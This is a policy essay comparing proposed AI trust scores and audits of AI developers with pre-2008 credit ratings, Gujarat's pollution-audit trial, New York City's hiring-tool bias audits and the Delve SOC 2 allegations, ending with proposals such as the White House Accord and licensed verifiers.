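Deployers have some advantages over judges. They can take weeks over a decision instead of minutes, run their own tests, and release a system to a hundred users before releasing it to everyone. They also have more control over the outcome. Bail seems to have changed few defendants' behavior in Dane County, whereas a system that a company refuses to deploy can't harm its customers. An accurate trust score could therefore do more good than an accurate bail score.

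The court studies also leave out the problem of rating shopping, since defendants don't choose who scores them.

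## The record of credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings before 2008 are the best-documented case of trusted scores failing on a large scale. Bond sellers could choose who rated their bonds, and they paid for the ratings.

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the top grade, and grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". The rating agency Fitch estimated from past defaults that 0.19 percent of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 3.74 percent of BBB bonds and 27.67 percent of B bonds (reproduced in Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009, *The Economics of Structured Finance*). A buyer could therefore turn a grade into a default rate, which nobody can yet do with an AI trust score.

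### Who paid for ratings and who needed them

John Moody began publishing ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, in manuals that investors bought. Around 1970, the rating agencies began charging bond issuers instead. *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs* (Mayer, 2010) repeats economist Lawrence White's explanation that photocopiers had let investors read the reports without paying. Agencies did not generally charge more for a better grade, but a reputation for generous grades brought in business, and issuers usually paid only when the deal closed.

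Regulators made ratings hard for many investors to do without. In 1936 a federal bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. State insurance commissioners eventually did the same for insurers, which had to sell any bond that fell below BBB. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, and it named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the agencies whose ratings counted.

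Later capital rules rewarded banks for choosing highly rated securities by requiring less capital for them, whether or not the ratings were right. A bank needed capital equal to 4 percent of the value of a mortgage or a lower-rated mortgage security, but only 1.6 percent for a security rated AA or better. With $4 million of capital, it could hold $100 million of lower-rated securities or $250 million of highly rated ones.

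In 1995, the head of Moody's rating practice warned the SEC about rules that depended on ratings, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023). He said that under such rules issuers were paying for "a license from a government", and agencies would have something to sell even if investors stopped believing them.

### How a small error became a large one

The agencies had learned to rate bonds issued by single companies, but the securities that failed were backed by many home loans. A bank collected the loans in a pool and sold claims on it, called tranches, which were ranked by priority. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and reached the top one only after wiping out all the others.

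Coval and colleagues explain the arithmetic with two bonds that each pay $1 and each have a 10 percent chance of default. A junior tranche absorbs the first dollar of losses, so the senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If p is the chance that one bond defaults and ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, the chance that the senior tranche fails is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The probability that both bonds default is 1 percent if they are independent, 2.8 percent (0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09) if their correlation is 0.2, and 10 percent if they always default together. In the last case, the senior tranche is no safer than a single bond. On Fitch's ten-year estimates, these probabilities correspond roughly to AA, the border between A− and BBB+, and below investment grade. Each bond's own risk is the same in all three cases, so an analyst could judge every bond correctly and still misjudge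 the tranche.

Banks then repeated the procedure with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts sold in tranches. Many CDOs held the middling tranches of mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, notes in its final report that those tranches could otherwise be hard to sell.

To see how fragile the resulting grades were, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years, which would put its rating just below investment grade. Defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2. The safest 88 percent of each pool still earned AAA, and the next 6 percent, the middle tranche, earned BBB−. When the researchers pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them again, the safest 94 percent of the new pool also earned AAA.

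The table gives the grades that two of these AAA tranches would have deserved if the assumptions had been wrong.

| Assumption about the bonds | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the repackaged pool |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed (5% default, correlation 0.2) | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% default | AAA | BBB range |
| 10% default | A range | too low to rate |
| Correlation 0.4 | A range | B range |
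| Correlation 0.6 | BBB range | C |

Raising the default rate from 5 to 7.5 percent would barely have changed the grade of the bonds themselves. At 10 percent, the repackaged middle tranche lost half its expected payoff.

Analysts had little data on which to base their assumptions. Lending to subprime borrowers, who have weak credit, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans were too new to have a history. Loans in the same pool often came from the same regions and years, which made them more likely to default together. The share of CDOs, by value, that held other structured securities rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

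### Downgrades and losses

About 60 percent of structured securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA from 2000 to 2007. In 2006 it gave that rating to 30 securities every working day, and 83 percent of the mortgage securities rated AAA that year were later downgraded.

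The US Senate's investigations subcommittee, under Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on one day in January 2008. CDOs built from other securities did especially badly. Coval and colleagues cite 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, of which 27 fell below investment grade.

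Only months earlier, the agencies' record had looked excellent. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P reported by mid-September 2007 that 0.04 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA and 1.09 percent of those it had rated BBB had ever defaulted. Those figures came mostly from years of rising house prices, when borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance. They were still low two months after the mass downgrades began because failing loans take time to cause a security to default.

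The losses, however, were smaller than the downgrades suggest. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that mortgage securities rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average by 2013, and that the subprime ones did particularly well. A small share of securities accounted for most of the losses. They call the misrating of AAA securities modest and dispute that it was a major cause of the crisis.

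Whether the average loss of 2.3 percent on AAA mortgage securities was modest depends on what one expects of a AAA rating. If a defaulting bond loses half its value, as Coval and colleagues assume, that loss implies a default rate of about 4.6 percent, which is between BBB and BBB− on Fitch's scale. The comparison is rough because one housing crash can't establish what the expected loss had been beforehand. It also excludes the CDOs made from these securities, for which *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard thesis, counts $542 billion in write-downs at financial institutions.

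### Pressure from issuers

Senator Levin told a 2010 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three largest agencies had doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, from under $3 billion to over $6 billion, mostly by rating complex products. The banks that brought this business had bargaining power over the agencies. Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that banks could use the agencies' rating software for free, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. A bank that couldn't agree with an agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another one.

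Some rating agency employees saw how this was affecting them. In an internal email reported by Insurance Journal (2011), an S&P employee described "a kind of Stockholm syndrome" toward the biggest issuers. An analyst quoted by the SEC thought her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but wrote that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". However, Griffin and Tang point out that the SEC reviewed more than two million messages and found only a few embarrassing ones. A search of any large company's messages would probably turn up some.

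Griffin and Tang looked for evidence of this pressure in the ratings themselves. They obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, including the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's own model. The agency adjusted this share upward in 84 percent of cases, and the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points on average. They were largest for the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the AAA share rose from 42.6 percent to 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the agency rated 85.3 percent AAA with almost no adjustment.

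CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by mid-2009. Analysts can be right to adjust a rating upward when they know something that the model leaves out, but the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance and other protections did not explain these adjustments. The adjustments seem to have made the predictions worse, like the overrides of most bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, and they mostly went in the direction that the paying customer wanted.

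The agency also applied its standards loosely. Until April 2007, 91.2 percent of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its own default standard for AA. Griffin and Tang conclude in the published version of their paper (2012) that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. Their evidence comes from one agency, which they don't name.

Rating shopping, in which issuers publish only the better of two ratings, explains only part of the problem. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, reports that AAA CDO tranches with ratings from both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those with only one. If shopping were the whole explanation, the tranches with one published rating should have done worse.

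The two agencies disagreed widely about how correlated defaults would be, and even about the quality of the assets, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each agency raised its result when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid extra for a second rating, but that rating was not fully independent of the first. Some ratings shopping probably happened as well, and Griffin and Tang cite research that found signs of it.

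### Whether investors were fooled

Bankers said afterwards that they had trusted the ratings. "Your basis was the rating," said James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns, according to Mayer. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that even a multibillion-dollar holding of such securities would not have caught his attention if the ratings were high. These statements may be true, but people who have lost billions have an obvious reason to say that they relied on an expert, and the ratings helped them defend their decisions after the losses as well as before.

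Prices are better evidence, because nobody sets a price to excuse a later loss. If investors had studied the securities for themselves, they would have demanded higher yields on those that later did badly than on others with the same rating. Adelino (2009), in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, found this pattern in mortgage securities rated below AAA, but found that the initial prices of AAA securities did not predict later performance. Apparently the buyers of riskier tranches did some research of their own and AAA buyers did little or none.

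*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that investors were also suspicious of large issuers, which agencies favor in Bolton and colleagues' model. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similar ones from small issuers, even when both were rated AAA. Their suspicion was justified, as the large issuers' securities later lost more of their value.

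These two results are compatible. An investor can know that an agency rates its big customers leniently without knowing which of their AAA securities are bad, and can demand a discount from the whole group of issuers without studying the loans. The extra yield was probably also too small. Structured securities would default mainly in a severe recession, when losses hurt most, and Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) found that many of them paid far less than alternatives with comparable payoffs. A buyer who compared them only with other AAA bonds could easily have thought the yield was generous when it was too low for the risk.

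Investors were partly fooled, but many also had reasons not to look closely. The Commission describes foreign investors who wanted something almost as safe as US government debt with a slightly higher return. They probably relied on the rating as information, and it was wrong. A high rating also reduced the capital that banks needed and allowed funds whose guidelines excluded lower grades to buy. A fund manager under pressure to raise returns might welcome a AAA rating on a security that paid more than AAA securities normally did. Lucas argues that when buyers like these want high ratings as much as the sellers do, nobody is left to complain that ratings are inflated.

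The Commission found that major banks assembling the securities checked samples of the loans they bought, knew that many fell short of the standards, and sold securities based on them without telling investors. It also found that these banks increasingly kept the senior tranches. The same bank could contain both knowing sellers and trusting buyers, because some employees knew about the loans while the executives above them saw a AAA-rated position. The Commission's general verdict, that "risk management became risk justification", is very close to the meaning of risk laundering, and here the banks laundered the risk for their own management as well as for customers.

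### Weighing the causes

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* blames the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few staff, and adds that regulation encouraged everyone to seek top grades. These factors were all present at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Lucas examined a period when S&P had no new fees to win by rating subprime mortgage bonds generously, because issuance had fallen from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and to almost nothing after that. In April 2008, UBS analysts predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind a set of market indices would lose principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. In July, the analysts named 257 bonds that they predicted would lose everything, and all of them eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of those as investment grade.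 Lucas concludes that decades of easy money had left S&P unable to analyze credit well, and that ending payment by issuers wouldn't restore that ability.

Lucas wrote some of the UBS forecasts, and almost any rater looks slow compared with the forecasters who turned out to be right. He does address the objection that banks might have punished S&P for downgrades by taking other business away. He thinks they couldn't, because many investors insisted on an S&P rating. But S&P had other reasons to delay. Each downgrade meant admitting a mistake, and some forced insurers to sell at terrible prices. The agency that Griffin and Tang studied also had a model that predicted better than its final ratings did, which suggests that it had the skill to rate more accurately but didn't use it. Lucas's narrower point still seems right, because removing a reason to inflate ratings doesn't create a reason to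 make them accurate.

Payment by issuers and regulatory reliance on ratings were both more than 30 years old by 2007, so they can't explain the timing on their own. The product being rated had changed. Coval and colleagues show that an honest agency could have misrated these securities badly, because it had so little data and tranches magnify errors so strongly. But honest mistakes should have gone in both directions, and most of the adjustments went up. The most likely explanation is that thin data left a lot of room for judgment and competition for fees pushed that judgment upward. Regulation did its damage mainly by giving many buyers a reason not to mind inflated ratings.

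This explanation fits CDOs better than ordinary mortgage securities, whose AAA tranches held up fairly well. It also leaves open how much the ratings contributed to the crisis as a whole. The Commission's majority wrote that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies", but four members dissented from the report (Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*).

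### What changed after 2008

Reformers tried several remedies from economic theory, with poor results. Bolton and colleagues recommended that sellers pay before they know their rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three agencies to charge for their initial reviews of mortgage securities whether or not the bank then hired them. According to Lucas, banks don't order reviews from agencies they know to be strict.

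Congress opened the market to more rating agencies in 2006. Lucas cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 30,000 ratings in which the newer agencies tended to give higher grades than the established ones, which is consistent with the model in which competition helps sellers choose among agencies. In 2010 the SEC changed its rules so that agencies a bank had not hired could see the data on a deal and publish unsolicited ratings. Lucas believes the change has probably led to no such ratings, because nobody pays for the work.

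The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argues that this failed. He finds that seven years after the act, regulations still referred to ratings and institutions still relied on them mechanically. Partnoy, a law professor, has maintained since 1999 that ratings are valuable mainly as "regulatory licenses", which give their holders access to markets even if the ratings contain little information.

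He thinks little of the new supervision either. An office at the SEC inspected the agencies every year and found many failures, but it didn't say which agency was responsible for each, so none lost its reputation. The SEC also blocked changes that would have made the agencies easier to sue.

Lucas, writing six years after Partnoy, says that ratings have disappeared from bank regulation and from insurers' capital rules for mortgage securities. The two may disagree partly because Lucas wrote later and partly because they address different questions. Lucas considers what the main financial rules require, while Partnoy also counts what institutions do out of habit. For example, a fund can keep "investment grade only" in its guidelines long after the regulator has dropped that requirement.

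The quality of ratings may not have fully recovered after the crisis. Griffin (2020) studied CDOs made from company loans during the pandemic and found that 8 percent of AAA tranches did not meet S&P's own modeling criteria at the time of the study. The CDOs' managers also traded in ways that made the CDOs look safer by the agencies' measures. Griffin owns consulting firms that work on financial questions, a possible conflict of interest, but the pattern resembles what he and Tang found in CDOs from before the crisis.

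### How far the comparison with AI scores goes

AI vendors who can run a rater's tests in advance are in much the same position as banks that had the rating agencies' software. They can adjust a system until it passes, so the score partly reflects those adjustments. The CDO ratings also suggest that agreement between raters can be misleading. Tranches with two ratings defaulted more often, yet an index that counts raters, as RiskRubric's confidence index does, would have been higher for them.

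The two-bond example applies almost unchanged to AI safeguards. Suppose 10 percent of attempts to extract personal data from a chatbot succeed, and the company adds a filter that misses 10 percent of such leaks. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of attempts succeed. If their failures have a correlation of 0.2, 2.8 percent do. If the same attacks defeat both, which could happen when the filter runs on the same model as the chatbot, 10 percent still succeed. The company can't determine which case it is in from separate good grades for the chatbot and the filter. A company that runs ten products on one well-graded model has the same problem, because a flaw in that model could affect all ten at once.

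The biggest difference between credit ratings and AI trust scores is that defaults are easy to count. A missed bond payment has a date and an amount, so agencies could compare decades of defaults with the grades they had given. With AI systems, people disagree about what counts as a failure, and the person harmed may never find out. AI scores therefore lack even the kind of track record that misled bond investors. They may acquire one, but a low failure rate in cautious early deployments would be as poor a guide to riskier uses as S&P's 0.04 percent figure was to a housing crash.

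Bond investors who distrusted the ratings could also check market prices. By the end of July 2007, the cost of insuring BBB− subprime bonds implied losses of around 60 percent on most of the indices Lucas examined. A deployer who doubts a vendor's B grade has no such prices to check and would have to pay for tests.

Unlike with bonds, no rule so far appears to make a particular rater's grade a condition of buying an AI system, and no bank needs less capital because it uses an A-rated model. Buyers of AI systems therefore have less reason to want a grade only because it permits a purchase. But some bond funds were limited by their own guidelines, and a company that adopts Hugging Face's suggested minimum of 75 creates a similar limit for itself. Its product teams will then need a score of at least 75 whether or not the score predicts anything. Partnoy warns that reliance on private raters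 is difficult to undo once it is in the rules, so a company that writes a minimum score into its purchasing policy would be wise to give that clause an expiry date.

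## Field evidence on auditors and certificates

Before 2008, bond sellers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Thin data and capital rules also helped inflate ratings, so it is unclear from that period how much this arrangement mattered. A cleaner test would change who hires the assessor for a random half of firms and keep the existing arrangement for the rest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report such a test of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

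### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which the plant picks and pays. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the state pollution board. The rules are strict on paper. Every member of an audit team needs a relevant degree, the team must be recertified every two years, and a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification.

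Nobody involved trusted the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

The trial ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers and the pollution board changed four things:

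- A lottery decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

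Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors didn't expect it. These auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, including 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, 59 percent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56 percent of readings met the standard, and auditors falsely reported compliance for another 29 percent. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

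In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparisons within the same firm show about the same effect. The same firm could be strict or lenient depending on who had hired it, so the change can't be explained by better auditors taking the reformed jobs.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

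Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The board's penalties explain why. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases. It did so in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit. Plants cut their pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. By the same logic, a deployer that rejects only F-rated AI systems gives the vendor of a D-rated one little reason to improve it, however honest the rater is.

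The old Gujarat audits fit Power's description of audits as a source of comfort. The reformed audits reduced pollution, so his description doesn't apply to all auditing.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial tested the four changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on the individual changes. Pollution reported by auditors in the reformed group declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports in the other group stayed flat. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, though another change at the same time could have produced the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat readings also mattered by themselves. Auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system, perhaps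 because they now thought they could be checked there too.

Higher income alone probably did little. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in either case, and they still reported differently.

The rest of the argument is reasoning about incentives. If a lottery assigns the auditor but nobody repeats the measurements, the plant can still offer a bribe. If somebody repeats the measurements but the plant chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Under any system, an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs will be tempted to invent the numbers. The trial is therefore strong evidence for the whole package, but little evidence about the effect of changing only who pays.

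Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the people who repeat the readings could start colluding with the auditors.

### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to obtain an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the tool, but the employer or the vendor still hires and pays the auditor, an arrangement similar to the old Gujarat system.

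The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long suspected discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it doesn't stop an employer from posting a bad ratio and continuing to use the tool.

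Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the audits of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 employers that had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They think the same discretion may explain the good ratios, since an employer that gets a bad one can conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool. Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where about 30 percent of plants filed no audit in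 a given year and Duflo and colleagues found signs that some of these plants were especially dirty.

The New York State Comptroller's office later reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These are only potential cases because the employer may be the only one who knows how it uses a tool. But a gap that wide suggests that the department wasn't looking hard and that employers had little reason to fear a check.

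A company buying hiring software shouldn't be very reassured by a vendor's posted ratio of 0.9. It would learn more by asking how many audits the vendor commissioned and whether it could have its own auditor repeat one on its own applicants.

### The Delve affair

Many buyers of AI systems also ask for a SOC 2 report, the usual proof in the US that a software supplier handles data securely. The supplier describes its security measures, such as who can reach customer data and how it makes backups, and an independent accounting firm examines the evidence and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the measures on a single date, and a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. The supplier hires the accountant, as firms did under Gujarat's old audit system, but professional rules require the accountant to design the tests and reach the conclusions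 independently.

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that promised to get companies through such audits in days. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts its valuation at $300 million. In March 2026, an anonymous client writing as DeepDelver accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of faking the process. DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that willing audit firms then signed off. According to DeepDelver, more than 99 percent of clients in the preceding six months had used one of two audit firms.

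The accusation relied on leaked reports. According to Development Corporate, a commentary site, the investigation found identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8 percent of 494 SOC 2 reports, which would be all but one.

Delve published a denial on March 20. Inc. reports that the company said most compliance platforms give clients a fixed set of standard controls, so some overlap between reports is normal. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and finalizing their own documents. It also denied generating the audit reports.

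The order of events would be much better evidence than the identical wording, which can't settle the dispute because honest use of a template would copy the typing errors too. If the auditors' conclusions existed before the client had submitted anything, as DeepDelver alleges, nobody had examined the evidence when the opinion was written. File histories and the auditors' working papers should show whether the conclusions came first.

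The price is another warning sign, if DeepDelver's account is accurate. Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and included a certificate for a second security standard and 200 hours of penetration testing (simulated attacks by hired experts). Even if the two audits cost nothing, $6,000 would pay only $30 an hour for the testing. Gujarat's auditors also charged less than the work would have cost. But a venture-funded start-up might sell at a loss to win customers, so a low price alone doesn't prove that the work wasn't done.

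DeepDelver's account also implicates the clients. It says that the company adopted security policies it knew to be untrue because it had no time to rewrite them. The company also published a Delve-made web page listing protections it didn't have, and used the page to close deals. By this account, the company misled its customers about its own risk. Those customers could have discovered a good deal with small checks of their own. For example, DeepDelver says that some of the company's laptops had no disk encryption, which a customer could have found by asking for proof from five machines.

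Some of Delve's best-known partners have distanced themselves from it. Delve had advertised the software company Lovable as a client. In a statement quoted in *The Delve Scandal*, by the blogger bsykes, Lovable said on the day of the denial that it had moved to a competitor in late 2025 and had since undergone an independent audit. The start-up investor Y Combinator also ended its relationship with Delve. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split, according to *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, the university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

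WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says that a class action followed, but it is a weak source for a legal claim. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A document that a manager filed as protection against blame could then become evidence against the company.

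### Proposals for auditing AI developers

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the controls required to pass an audit are settled.

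There are three other proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside audits of the most advanced developers. The nonprofit Fathom promotes private verifiers licensed by the government (*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance and leaving the checking to insurers. The table compares all four proposals with Gujarat.

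| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | What happens to a careless assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Could lose certification, but the board seldom relied on the reports |
| Gujarat, reformed | A lottery | A central pool | Repeat readings expose errors; lower pay in year two |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Not specified |
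| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Undecided, with standard terms to limit shopping | Undecided | An oversight body could revoke accreditation |
| Licensed verifiers | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | The government could revoke the license |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, which the developer picks | The developer, through premiums | The insurer pays claims |

### The Accord and its critics

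Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord leaves a large gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her company would gain if accreditation became the norm.

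Desai's description of the gap still seems right. But Gujarat already had qualified teams, certification and a cap on how long a firm could serve one client, and its auditors still passed about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. Of her remedies, independent quality review is the most promising, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests. A reviewer who only read the file would have approved the Gujarat reports, because invented readings just below the pollution limit look compliant.

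Brundage and colleagues report that assessors currently often get only a few weeks or even days with a model, usually through the same kind of interface customers use, and almost never see training data or internal documentation. Their access to the next model depends on staying on good terms with the developer. This can compromise even an assessor that takes no money from the company, so a central fund wouldn't make assessors independent unless their access were also guaranteed.

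Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend soon for the leading companies, auditors use more confidential information and examine the whole organization. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A buyer who sees only the word "audited" could easily assume a fourth-level audit when the auditor did a first-level one.

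The proposal warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may become rubber stamps. It lists alternatives, such as funds run by regulators, industry levies and payment by insurers, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat trial provides good evidence on one of these, a central pool, but tested it only together with the lottery and the repeat readings. Several of the proposal's many authors work for organizations that would carry out or insure such audits, which may make them more optimistic about audits in general but doesn't obviously give them a reason to question who pays.

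The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. That board's record is mixed. Brundage and colleagues note that its inspectors still found superficial, box-checking work years after Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor stood to lose a lot of money by displeasing it.

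### Repeating tests on AI systems

Repeating an AI test is harder than sampling a chimney twice. In Gujarat, two teams sampled the same outlet with the same equipment, typically ten days apart. AI developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues report that providers may substitute a weaker version when their servers are overloaded. Many tests also depend on private prompts or particular settings. If a second team gets a different result, the first team may have been careless, or the model may have changed.

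A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by keeping the tested version available and unchanged until a second team had finished testing it. This would work well for a measurable claim, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but would help little in judging a company's safety culture. The second team would have no measurement to repeat, so there would be no fair way to dock an auditor's pay for inaccuracy.

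Assigning assessors by lottery is also difficult because there are so few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI, and many of their organizations specialize, for example in deception or biological risks. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for its lottery. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and such assignments would suit AI developers. Where only two organizations are qualified in a narrow specialty, it might be better for both to do the test and publish both results.

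### Licensed verifiers

Under Fathom's model, the government sets the required safety outcomes, and licensed private organizations compete to verify that AI systems achieve them. Developers that opt in gain a recognized mark and some legal certainty. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for independent verification after hacking incidents involving AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026. They reasoned that the public knew of the failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both have a stake in the model, since Freedman is Fathom's chief executive and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, developed the underlying idea. Their point about disclosure is strong, but it supports inspections in general as much as it supports licensed verifiers.

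Lawmakers have begun to take up the idea. Weil reports that Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five verifiers and that a similar bill failed in California. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House in July, would have required the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. The bill has since been revised, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) lists it among three federal proposals that had not become law by December 4.

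Weil objects that the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier, as bond sellers did with rating agencies. Advocates answer that the government can revoke the license of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that the government would need expertise to second-guess verifiers, and that they were hired because it lacked that expertise. Fathom acknowledges part of this problem when it criticizes OpenAI's proposal as the weakest of three because developers would hire their auditors without rules to protect the auditors' financial independence.

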